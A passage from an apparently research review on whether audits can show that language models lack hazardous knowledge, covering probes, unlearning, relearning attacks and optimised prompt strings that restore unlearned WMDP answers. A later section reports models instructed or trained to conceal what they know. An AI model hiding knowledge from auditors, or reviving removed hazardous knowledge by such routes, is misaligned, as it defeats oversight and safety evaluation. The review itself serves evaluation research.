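How much the strictly filtered model seems to know therefore depends on the format. Taken at face value, its score on the 868 questions would mean that it knew roughly 13 percent of the answers, while its chance-level score without the options suggests that it knew almost none. The lower figure is more plausible given what O'Brien and colleagues know about the training data, but an auditor with only the scores could not choose between the two.

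### From ordinary facts to hazardous ones

None of the recall studies used hazardous facts, which are likely to be rarer than most of the facts they did use. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. But it directly recalled only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Thinking also helped more with rare facts.

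If hazardous facts followed this pattern, a frontier model would often fail to state facts it had stored, but this would only modestly affect a well-designed test. With a direct recall rate of 63.3 percent, the rule-of-three limit for 300 wrong answers would rise from about 1 percent of the subject to about 1.6 percent.

But even an obscure Wikipedia page may be far more prominent in training data than a detail in a few specialist papers. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of text. Models presumably don't store facts that are rare enough, and a wrong answer about such a fact is good evidence that it is missing.

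Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied a much wider range of rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked 8,913 references. For 16 of the models, they fitted the quality of the references to an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

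P is the number of weights in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the curve, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation. Finding no hazardous knowledge in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same text has none. But Smith and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote, so their curve cannot show whether poor results on rare topics come from missing facts or from failed recall.

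Frontier models can do well even on little-known facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,094 questions about such facts, and the three strongest gave no verified answer in only 2.2 to 2.7 percent of cases. This measure was fairly lenient, because the sources give more than one account of each fact and any one of them was enough to avoid a complete failure. More often, the models gave one account and left out another, which could look like ignorance under a marking scheme that accepts only one answer.

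The studies of recall also used questions with short, definite answers, such as a name or a place. Some hazardous knowledge is more like an explanation or a procedure, which a model may encode only in part. Most of the models had also not been trained to unlearn the facts in question. Unlearning may suppress recall much more than it removes what the model has encoded. If so, the rates for ordinary models would greatly overstate how often a wrong answer from an unlearned model means that the fact is missing.

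To find out how far the results carry over, researchers would need harmless specialist facts that appear in a known number of training documents, from a handful to thousands. They would test encoding and recall in two models that differ only in whether their training included those documents. Results from the model trained without them would show how often the context reveals the answer. Comparing the two models would show how often a wrong answer means that a fact is missing, at each level of rarity. If encoding declined before recall as facts became rarer, low scores on rare facts would be good evidence of absence. If recall declined first, low scores would be least reliable for rare facts, which are the ones a certificate has to cover.

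Much of what this would require already exists. The filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues could serve as such a pair, and Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure to work on other collections of text. However, those models are small and weak, so a developer would probably have to train a larger pair to learn much about frontier models. Anyone checking the result on hazardous facts would also have to do so in private, because an encoding test gives the model the passage that leads up to each fact.

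## Whether reading a model's internal states can show absence

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it failed to produce a fact it holds. An auditor who has the weights can investigate further by training a probe to find the right answer in the model's internal states, as Gekhman and colleagues did for ordinary facts. Studies from 2026 differ on whether an auditor can safely conclude that the model lacks the fact if the probe finds nothing either, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their probes.

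### What a probe result means

A probe may give right answers because it is reading the model's knowledge, or because it learned the task from its own training examples. It may fail because the model lacks the knowledge, because the probe is too simple to read the information, or because it was applied to the wrong layer or word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe learns by itself. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe could succeed at this control task only by memorising which label went with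 which word. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which essentially computes weighted sums of the numbers in an internal state, scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26 points. Although the two probes did about equally well on the real task, the linear probe's score was much better evidence about ELMo. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

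Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but not how much it can infer from other things the model has learned. Measuring that requires a model that never learned the facts. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe recognised 98.2 percent of images of one class from the internal states of the original image classifier, and 45.1 percent from those of a classifier trained without that class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also reports substantial probe accuracy on a model that was not trained on the images. Evidently, the features a classifier learns from other images help a probe recognise classes the classifier was not trained on.

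Probes can also find an apparent signal of memorisation in a language model that has learned nothing. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to distinguish passages that a model had memorised from reworded versions, then tested it on passages it had not seen. From its accuracy they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe at telling apart two versions that the model had not memorised. The difference averaged 0.323 for Pythia-70M, a small open model. It averaged 0.188, more than half as much, for a network of the same design with random weights, which had learned nothing.

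Negative results from probes are also hard to interpret. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point. Braun used probes to look for signs that models had seen benchmark questions in training. The probes found no significant sign even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the questions. This may not have been a mistake, since a model may not remember a question it was trained on, but the probes did not reveal a known training history. Another result seemed significant at first (p = 0.0075), but not after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for superficial differences between the sets of questions (p = 0.0745).

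A probe that scores far below chance can still reveal that a model holds the information. If a probe with two possible answers is wrong every time, reversing its answers makes it right every time. Rupa and Andy found a raw accuracy of zero in one layer of a model they had trained to suppress memorised text. An auditor who relied on that figure would have wrongly reported a successful erasure.

### Two early results on unlearned models

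The first studies to probe language models after unlearning reached opposite conclusions. In 2024, Li and colleagues used linear probes on every layer of two unlearned models, with 7 and 34 billion weights. The probes' accuracy on WMDP was near chance, from which they concluded that unlearning had not merely masked the knowledge.

In 2024, Lynch and colleagues probed the model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. They used 1,239 trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and trained a linear probe for every layer. The probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and slightly less accurate for hard ones. Both sets of probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

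The easy questions had less plausible wrong options, so the probes may have learned to detect an option that did not belong. Lynch and colleagues did not probe a model that had never been trained on the books, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from such clues. They also tried probes trained without labelled answers, and the results varied widely between layers. They suggest these probes may have detected some feature other than the truth.

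The two studies examined different kinds of unlearning, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Harry Potter method trained a model on text in which generic words replaced the books' distinctive ones, which mainly teaches the model to write something else. Li and colleagues' method directly disrupts a model's internal states, so a probe that reads those states is much more likely to fail.

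### Testing which answer a model recognises

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the strongest case for probes. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, which examiners use to find out whether a suspect knows details of a crime. The examiner presents a true detail among plausible decoys and measures the suspect's physical response to each. A suspect who recognises the true detail should respond to it more strongly, even while denying any knowledge of it. Someone who does not know the detail has no reason to respond to it differently.

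For a language model, the test works as follows:

1. The tester collects questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. The model processes each question together with its answer options. The tester records the internal state at the last token of every option, in one chosen layer.
3. For each question, the tester subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction, w, that tends to separate right options from wrong ones.
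4. For a new question, the tester scores each option by how far its state x lies along that direction, r = x · w. The option with the highest score is the one the model "recognises".

Recognition is the share of questions on which the highest-scoring option is correct. Dingeto compares recognition on hidden answers with recognition on questions the model does not know. Recognition on these unknown questions is usually somewhat above the chance level of 0.25.

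| What was done to the model | Recognition | Recognition on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer wrongly (eight models from five families) | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A password lock added by other researchers | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit breaking, a safety method that blocks answers | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
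| Unlearning with RMU (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.39, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Unlearning with RMU (Qwen2.5-7B, biology) | 0.36, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |

These results suggest that the test can distinguish a model that will not answer from one that cannot. Circuit breaking and RMU both stop a model from giving dangerous answers, but only RMU removed the sign of recognition. When Dingeto made a model unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition fell most in that subject, to 0.34, but it also fell in biology, from 0.91 to 0.68, and in chemistry, from 0.76 to 0.51.

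Dingeto also found evidence that the model uses the direction when it answers. Adding the direction to the internal states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. This makes it less likely that the readout only reflects the wording of the options. It does not show that the direction is necessary for correct answers, which Dingeto tried and failed to establish.

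The RMU average of 0.39 is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.49. If the test works as well as before on any facts that remain, and recognition of the others falls to 0.35, a reading of 0.39 would mean that about 8 percent of the original facts were still readable, and 0.49 would mean about 28 percent. The data are therefore consistent both with complete removal and with a model that still holds a good deal of the material.

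### How a known fact can look unknown

The test's result depends on which layer and token are read. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition of hidden answers was at the unknown level in the early layers, reached 0.85 at layer 24 of 43 and fell back towards the unknown level in the last layers. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last reduced recognition from 0.85 to 0.53.

Gemma 3 is the clearest example of a misleading score. A few numbers in its internal states are extremely large, and they outweighed the rest when Dingeto first calculated the scores. Recognition was only 0.389, almost exactly the level that RMU had left in Gemma 2, although Gemma 3 had the knowledge. Recognition rose to 0.735 after Dingeto put all the numbers on a common scale. An auditor who used only the first scores could easily have concluded that Gemma 3 lacked the knowledge.

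A sensible precaution is to show that the test works on something the model does know. Dingeto did this in the RMU experiment, where a check of the readout scored 0.751 while recognition of the unlearned material was at the level for unknown facts. Auditors may not need hazardous questions to set up the test. Dingeto calculated a direction from MMLU's general academic questions, and it gave a recognition of 0.803 on WMDP. As few as ten known questions were enough to find a good direction. This could be useful for a model trained on filtered data, which has no earlier version that knew the hazardous facts.

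But showing that the readout works on harmless material does not fully validate a finding of no hazardous knowledge. RMU disturbs internal states specifically on dangerous subjects, so the readout could fail on those subjects while still working on others, whether or not the facts are still in the weights.

The method also measures groups of questions better than it judges single answers. Dingeto built a detector that looks for a mismatch between the option a model recognises and the one it gives. When comparing a concealed answer with one the model did not know, the detector scored the concealed answer higher 72 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. This accuracy is useful in an audit, but the detector makes too many errors to certify that a particular fact is missing.

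### Recovering written answers from internal states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear probe that detects nothing can give false reassurance. Their paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, begins with a theorem about a language model's last step, in which the output layer turns an internal state into token probabilities.

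Let S be the sensitive content of an answer, R the final internal state, C the text so far and Z the token that the model produces. Now choose one direction in the space of internal states. Let μ be the average position along that direction for each possible value of S, and let τ² be the variance of the random noise around it. Finally, let ε measure how strongly the output layer responds to movement along the direction. Under some assumptions about the noise,

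I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, and N(μ) is the entropy power, which measures how widely μ is spread. If moving along the direction raises all token scores equally, the token probabilities do not change, so ε is zero and the output carries no information about S through this direction. But N(μ) does not depend on the output layer, so the internal state can carry as much information about S as before.

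The theorem shows that outputs and internal states can differ in how much information they contain about S, but not that unlearning causes this in practice. The two bounds are also not quite comparable, because only the bound on outputs holds the question fixed. An internal state normally records the question, and the question determines the right answer. The states of a model that never learned the fact could therefore contain plenty of information about S when the question isn't held fixed.

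Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that write answers in words. For each layer of the unlearned model, they trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the right answers directly from the internal states at that layer. They trained it on 80 percent of the questions that the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the other 20 percent.

One question in a set about news had the answer 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on a late layer of each model produced 2005. On TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, almost every unlearning method left more information in the model's internal states than in its answers.

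For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues turned the biology questions into open-ended ones and had another language model grade the answers. RMU had looked best on the original multiple-choice test, where Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 percent after RMU, 41.6 percent after SimNPO and 42.5 percent after NPO. SimNPO and NPO both train a model to make unwanted answers less likely. Under the text-generating probe, however, the RMU model was substantially more vulnerable than the others. The probe also recovered considerable content from the other models, even though their own written answers had received grades near zero. The paper presents the probe's WMDP grades only as a graph, so it is hard to tell how much of the original knowledge they represent.

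The study's main weakness is the lack of a control model that had never learned the facts. The probes were trained on hundreds of correct answers about the same subjects as the test, so some of the knowledge "recovered" may have come from that training. TOFU's forgotten material consists of 400 questions about 20 authors. If the researchers split these at random, a probe would have been trained on about 16 questions about each author and tested on the other four. It could have used an author's background from the training questions to predict the remaining answers. On WMDP, it could have picked up the field's vocabulary and the kinds of answer the questions call for.

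A related method uses a second language model to describe in words what another model's internal states contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions about facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64 percent, but the same model had the same average when given only the question and no internal states. When the describing model knew facts that the target model did not, it often answered from its own knowledge.

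This objection applies less strongly to Reisizadeh and colleagues, because they built their probes from the unlearned model's own output layer rather than from a second model with its own knowledge. But it shows why a probe's fluent, correct answer does not establish where the knowledge came from. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be a suitable comparison for WMDP. If a text-generating probe did nearly as well on those models, most of its success would have to come from somewhere other than the filtered documents.

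Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model so that probes of this kind recover less. On TOFU, PARS scored 13.0, the lowest of the methods they compared, while the original model scored 26.7. After brief retraining, the PARS score rose to 20.4, the same as NPO's.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies overlap on Zephyr-7B after unlearning, which makes it possible to compare their methods on WMDP's biology questions:

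| Method | What it has to find | Result after unlearning | Standard for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | The right option | 31.2 percent | Guessing (25 percent) |
| Linear probe (Li and colleagues) | The right option | Slightly better than guessing | Guessing (25 percent) |
| Recognition test (Dingeto) | The right option | 0.46, down from 0.91 | Questions the model does not know |
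| Text-generating probe (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | The right answer in words | More content than after NPO or SimNPO | None |

The papers disagree less about Zephyr-7B than their main conclusions suggest. Dingeto writes in summary that recognition falls to the level of questions a model never knew. But Zephyr-7B remained at 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO, above the level for unknown questions in any of the eight models compared. The confidence interval for RMU extends down to 0.39, so the evidence is not decisive, but some information about the answers probably remained readable. Qwen2.5-7B did fall to its level for unknown questions, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test it.

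The probes also differ greatly in flexibility. Dingeto's test measures a single direction, so it will miss an answer that the model represents in another way. RMU pushes internal states towards a random direction, which could easily destroy the signal that Dingeto measures but leave other traces of the answer. The text-generating probe can adjust a separate set of weights for every token in the model's vocabulary, so it is much more likely to find such traces. It is also much more likely to learn the answers itself, the problem Hewitt and Liang identified with their more flexible probe. Without a control, it is impossible to tell which explains the difference.

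The researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. Dingeto treats knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training might. Reisizadeh and colleagues require that the internal states contain no information about the answer, a standard that even a model that doesn't know the answer might fail. Deeb and Roger's definition is stricter than Dingeto's because it also requires the removal of facts that remain in the weights but that no prompt can bring back.

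Rupa and Andy provide better evidence that internal traces can remain after a model's outputs change, because one of their experiments includes a model that never learned the material. They trained a small model to recall secret sentences, then trained it further to imitate a teacher model that had never memorised them. The probability that it would recall a secret fell to about 1 in 38,000. Although the two models then behaved alike, a probe for memorised text scored 0.922 on the retrained model, compared with at most 0.661 on the teacher.

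That experiment concerned word-for-word memorisation in a very small model, so it may not apply to facts about biology in a large one. The researchers' comparison of unlearning methods on Pythia-70M is less informative because, although the probe scored 0.929 on the original model, the best score across several layers would reach that level about one time in 20 with randomly shuffled labels.

### Concealment in larger models

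Examining models' internal states matters more as models get larger, because their outputs may reveal less. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models conceal their knowledge of a harmless topic, such as athletes or cities. They asked the models for short stories unrelated to the topic and trained a classifier to tell, from the stories alone, which models were concealing something.

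The classifier was right about 98 percent of the time when the models had been trained further to conceal the topic, apparently because the training made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. When the models had simply been instructed to conceal it, the classifier was right about 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ten computer science students who judged samples from one of the models were right 64 percent of the time on instructed concealment, but agreed little with one another.

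The classifier did no better than chance at detecting instructed concealment in models with more than 70 billion weights, even when it had trained on stories from the model it was judging. Using a larger classifier did not help. In one family of models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, instructed concealment became harder to detect as the models grew, while concealment produced by training remained easy to detect at every size. Ashok and colleagues do not know why size has this effect.

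An auditor who has the weights can avoid this problem by running the model without the hidden instruction, but one who can only send prompts to a company's service cannot tell whether there is such an instruction. Ashok and colleagues therefore call for auditors to have access to the weights.

Dingeto also found that internal states were most useful when outputs gave the least evidence of concealment. When Gemma 2 9B gave its false answers with more confidence, a detector based on its outputs became much worse at telling concealment from honest answers, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 (0.5 is chance). A detector based on internal states stayed near 0.95. Dingeto ran each experiment on a single graphics processor, so the results don't show whether this advantage holds for the much larger models on which Ashok and colleagues' classifier failed.

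The recognition test works only for facts for which the tester has a right answer and plausible wrong ones. Dingeto extended it to questions without answer options by using answers the model had generated, but this worked less well and covered only short factual questions. A model trained against a probe can also defeat that probe, so the test, like Yang and Yeung's screen, is suitable only for models that nobody has designed to beat it.

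Dingeto acknowledges that a readout that finds no trace of a fact cannot show whether unlearning erased the fact or the model never held it. This ambiguity matters little for a certificate of absence, which would be true in either case. The greater danger, which Deeb and Roger pointed out, is that a fact can stay in the weights without showing up in the internal states.

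## Whether retraining uncovers old knowledge or teaches new

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can bring back facts that neither questions nor probes reveal. If the model then answers correctly, and the retraining could not have taught it the answers, it must have held that knowledge before retraining. The hard part is making sure the retraining did not teach it the answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

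One test is to retrain an unlearned model on the removed facts and measure how quickly it recovers them. Deeb and Roger objected in 2024 that this test has no reliable baseline, since a model that never contained the facts would also learn them eventually. They instead retrain the model on four fifths of the removed facts and test it on the rest. If unlearning only trained the model not to output the facts, retraining on most of them may make it output the others too.

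Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using RMU and two other unlearning methods. They chose three sets of facts that the model had picked up in its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlaps. They report the result as

recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

where each A is a model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the same retraining. Retraining the original model as well allows for general benefits such as practice with the question format.

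The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method and every set, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Harsher unlearning did not prevent recovery. Even after RMU cut the model's accuracy to 25 percent on material it was meant to keep, the retrained model still did well on the years set.

A recovery rate of 88 percent does not mean that 88 percent of the facts survived, because some correct answers come from guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions. The unlearned model would then score about 62 percent after retraining, which is 81 percent of the original's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36 percent.

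This helps interpret Deeb and Roger's fourth set, which paired invented people with random birth years. They taught these facts to the model and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are easier to remove, and warn that tests using such facts can make unlearning look better than it is. The warning also applies to TOFU and to Yang and Yeung's invented facts.

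Researchers now use the test to compare newer unlearning methods, as in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), and some of these methods withstand it better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that appear to retain equally little knowledge before retraining, and finds that its method leaves less to recover than the method it builds on. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five topics brought back only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, though the number of right answers rose from 3 to 8 to 9 during retraining. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 8 to 26 percent.

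*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining raised the WMDP accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, an older method, by 27 percentage points. It also found that some models recovered little because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. A low recovery rate therefore suggests successful unlearning only if the model has kept those abilities.

### Unrelated text as a test

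O'Brien and colleagues published the clearest comparison of hidden and missing knowledge. They applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model, training it so that its internal states on dangerous subjects no longer resembled the original ones. The resulting model scored about as low as the filtered models on the biology proxy questions. When they retrained both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

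The circuit-broken model recovered its knowledge after training on encyclopedia text, but the filtered models learned nothing measurable from the same text. Even if the text contained a little relevant biology, it cannot explain the recovery, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge. An auditor can conclude this without trusting anyone's account of how the developer trained it.

The result for the filtered models is weaker evidence on its own, because a model can retain knowledge that this kind of test does not bring back. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unlearned models did not recover after training on irrelevant samples but recovered fully after training on relevant ones. Rupa and Andy edited a small model to suppress a secret sentence, then trained it on other material. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3 percent, although a probe could still detect the secret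 perfectly. A single training step on the secret itself brought it back. An auditor who used only unrelated text would have passed these models. O'Brien and colleagues can conclude more about their filtered models because they know what the filter removed and because the models also resisted long retraining on related text.

It is also hard to know in advance which text will count as unrelated. Earlier research suggested that recovery depends on how closely the subject of the retraining text matches that of the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this research had given some kinds of text more training steps than others. With the number of steps evened out, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test on the Harry Potter books, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about the characters.

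Yoon and colleagues think similarity of sentence form matters more than similarity of topic. They made a model forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors and asked it for their full names. Retraining on name questions about other authors brought back more names than retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors. The model had to write each name exactly, and it could hardly have learned the names from questions about different people, so they had evidently survived unlearning. A tester who retrained only on other facts about the same authors might have missed them.

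### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many such tests cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about the writers described in TOFU. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these people beforehand, yet its accuracy on other questions from the set improved significantly. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might report that the forgotten knowledge had come back.

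The improvement probably came from patterns in the questions. There were ten questions about each author, so some training questions may also have revealed facts about authors in the test. Either way, dividing the questions in two does not make the halves independent. Deeb and Roger chose their facts to avoid this problem, and the 31.2 percent score on the birthdays shows that they largely succeeded there.

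Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that search automatically for a string of text which, placed before each question, gets an unlearned model to answer. In one published test, a string of 100 tokens raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 percent. They compare the information needed to specify that many answers with the most that the string could hold:

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

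100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The first line counts two bits for each four-option question answered correctly, and the second uses the model's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. But the search used fewer than ten of the questions, so it is hard to see how it could have encoded answers to the rest. It may instead have found a general trick for multiple-choice tests, which would be misleading in a different way.

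Feng and colleagues' other main objection is that the results depend on the answer format. The unlearned models they retrained regained about their original scores when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared those of the full answers. The difference was largest for models unlearned with NPO. In their version of the prompt test, the model scored 53.9 percent when they compared letters, but 26.3 percent, barely above guessing, when they checked its written answers.

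This means that the claim "retraining recovered the knowledge" can hold in one format but not another. It does not show that the knowledge was missing, because ordinary models also recognise many answers that they fail to produce, and retraining on answer letters may not help a model write sentences.

### How the studies measure up

Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*) and cover the ways people will use the model, including for open-ended answers (*downstream task awareness*). They recommend that testers disclose the limit they set on added information and report how much knowledge appears in each format.

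| Test | Could the retraining have taught the answers? | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, facts from original training | Unlikely if the facts are independent, but there was no never-taught model to check | Multiple choice |
| Deeb and Roger, invented birthdays | Very little, since a never-taught model reached only 31.2 percent | Multiple choice |
| O'Brien and colleagues, encyclopedia text | No, since the filtered models did not improve | Choice among fixed answers |
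| Yoon and colleagues, fictitious authors | Very unlikely, since the names had to match exactly | Written answers |

Deeb and Roger's WMDP result matters most for hazardous knowledge, but it is more vulnerable to these objections than their result on birthdays. They could not compare Llama 3 with a version that had never been trained on the material. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that training such a model is usually too expensive. However, retraining is unlikely to have taught most of the answers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model extensively on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, its WMDP score rose by only about two percentage points.

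Feng and colleagues cite another result that is harder to explain as new learning. An unlearned model scored 29.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions. After retraining on a handful of examples from outside the material it was meant to forget, it scored 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4 percent. The gain is about 400 more right answers, far more than a few examples could contain. Just learning to pick the longest option could not explain the score either, since that gives 46 percent.

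A test can also break the first principle and still be informative if it has the right control. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, then trained both on Korean, which taught them the language. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, so it must have kept something that its outputs did not show. Its speed would have been hard to interpret without that comparison.

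Yang and Yeung found a related problem when they retrained models on invented facts the models already knew and measured how much the models' behaviour changed on other material. In 31 of 45 cases, the change exceeded the limit they set for a properly unlearned model, and it tended to grow with more retraining. A tester who did not know this would have blamed unlearning for changes that the test caused.

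### When a probe finds nothing and retraining succeeds

Probing and retraining can give conflicting evidence, as they did for Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues' linear probes found almost no sign of the targeted knowledge after RMU. But when Deeb and Roger ran their retraining test on the RMU version that Li and colleagues had provided, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to unlearning.

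One explanation is that the facts remained in the weights, but RMU scrambled the internal states so that they no longer carried those facts. Retraining could undo the scrambling without teaching the facts again. Another is that the states still contained some of the information, but the probes were too simple to find it. Dingeto's readout gives the second explanation some support, because on Zephyr-7B after RMU it stayed above the usual level for unknown questions. In both cases, an auditor who took the probe result as proof of absence would have been wrong.

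The probes would have been right only if retraining had taught the model the answers or how to guess them. A version of Zephyr-7B that had never been taught the answers could settle this, but none exists. Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions, so new learning seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery.

Finding nothing with both probes and retraining strengthens the case for absence, but both methods may miss the same knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their retraining test could fail if each fact were hidden in a separate part of a model's weights, because undoing the hiding of some facts would not help recover the others. They built a model to withhold particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent, which is reassuring, but they are unsure how well this result carries over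 to more natural cases.

Peleg and colleagues tried to predict from a model's internal states, without retraining it, how much unlearned knowledge could be recovered. They compared the model's states on questions about a subject with its states on anonymised versions of the same questions, and measured how consistent the differences were. In about 45 unlearned models, less consistent differences went with less recovery from examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude). For other ways of recovering knowledge, different measures worked better, and the direction of the relationship could change. An auditor could use these measures to choose which models to retrain first, but they are much too imprecise to replace retraining.

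### Two meanings of absence

A certificate of absence might mean that nobody can currently get a fact out of the model as it stands. Or it might mean that restoring the fact would take at least a stated amount of money, computing or expertise. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second. Dingeto's definition of erasure is close to the first standard.

"Not retrievable now" may be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers and that customers cannot retrain, because the company can withdraw the model if someone finds a new way to get the facts out. That standard is a poor one for open weights and for hosted models that customers can retrain. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, harmless training was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a business adapting a model protected this way to its own documents could restore the knowledge by accident.

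Whether a hazardous fact is hard to regain is closer to what a regulator would want to know about an open-weight model, because an attacker does not care whether retraining revives the fact or teaches it. But a fact could be hard to regain even though the model still contains it, if the developer had only made the model hard to retrain. Such protection may also be weaker than it looks. Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist retraining, and after searching more thoroughly for a method that worked, they got it to do as well as the original model.

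The cost of retraining depends on the attacker as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be the main expense and think collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They do not know how much harder it would be to collect truly dangerous text. Someone who already had the text would pay much less, so a certificate would have to include assumptions about what the attacker has.

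The time it takes to teach the fact to a model that never knew it is a natural standard for judging unlearning. A model that relearns the fact faster after unlearning has kept something useful, but if relearning takes just as long, whatever remains saves an attacker little time. Models trained on filtered data meet this standard because they never learned the fact, unless the filter missed something. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method aims to exceed it by making a filtered model harder to teach.

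Lee and colleagues trained a new network from scratch to imitate an unlearned model's outputs, and in some of their experiments it relearned the removed material almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A variant that starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning at its strongest setting, with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. These comparisons used small models and harmless skills such as Korean and multiplication. They also required a model that had never learned the skill, which few developers will have for hazardous biology unless they have already trained one on filtered data.

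## Whether missing facts mean missing capability

Even if an auditor could establish beyond doubt which facts a model holds, on one view a regulator still should not rely on the result, because the danger depends on what a person can do with the model. The model may be able to read a missing fact in a document, and even with every fact it may be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a hypothetical AI company that gives its model harder and harder tests. The model might know many obscure facts about viruses and still be unable to write a protocol, which is a step-by-step plan for an experiment. If it can write protocols, it may not be able to work out why one failed. Even if it can do that for an expert, a layperson may not know what to ask, or may lack the manual skill to follow the advice. The essay quotes a molecular biologist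 who compares trying a new protocol to making meringues. The first batch will probably disappoint, because every kitchen differs a little from the one where the recipe was written.

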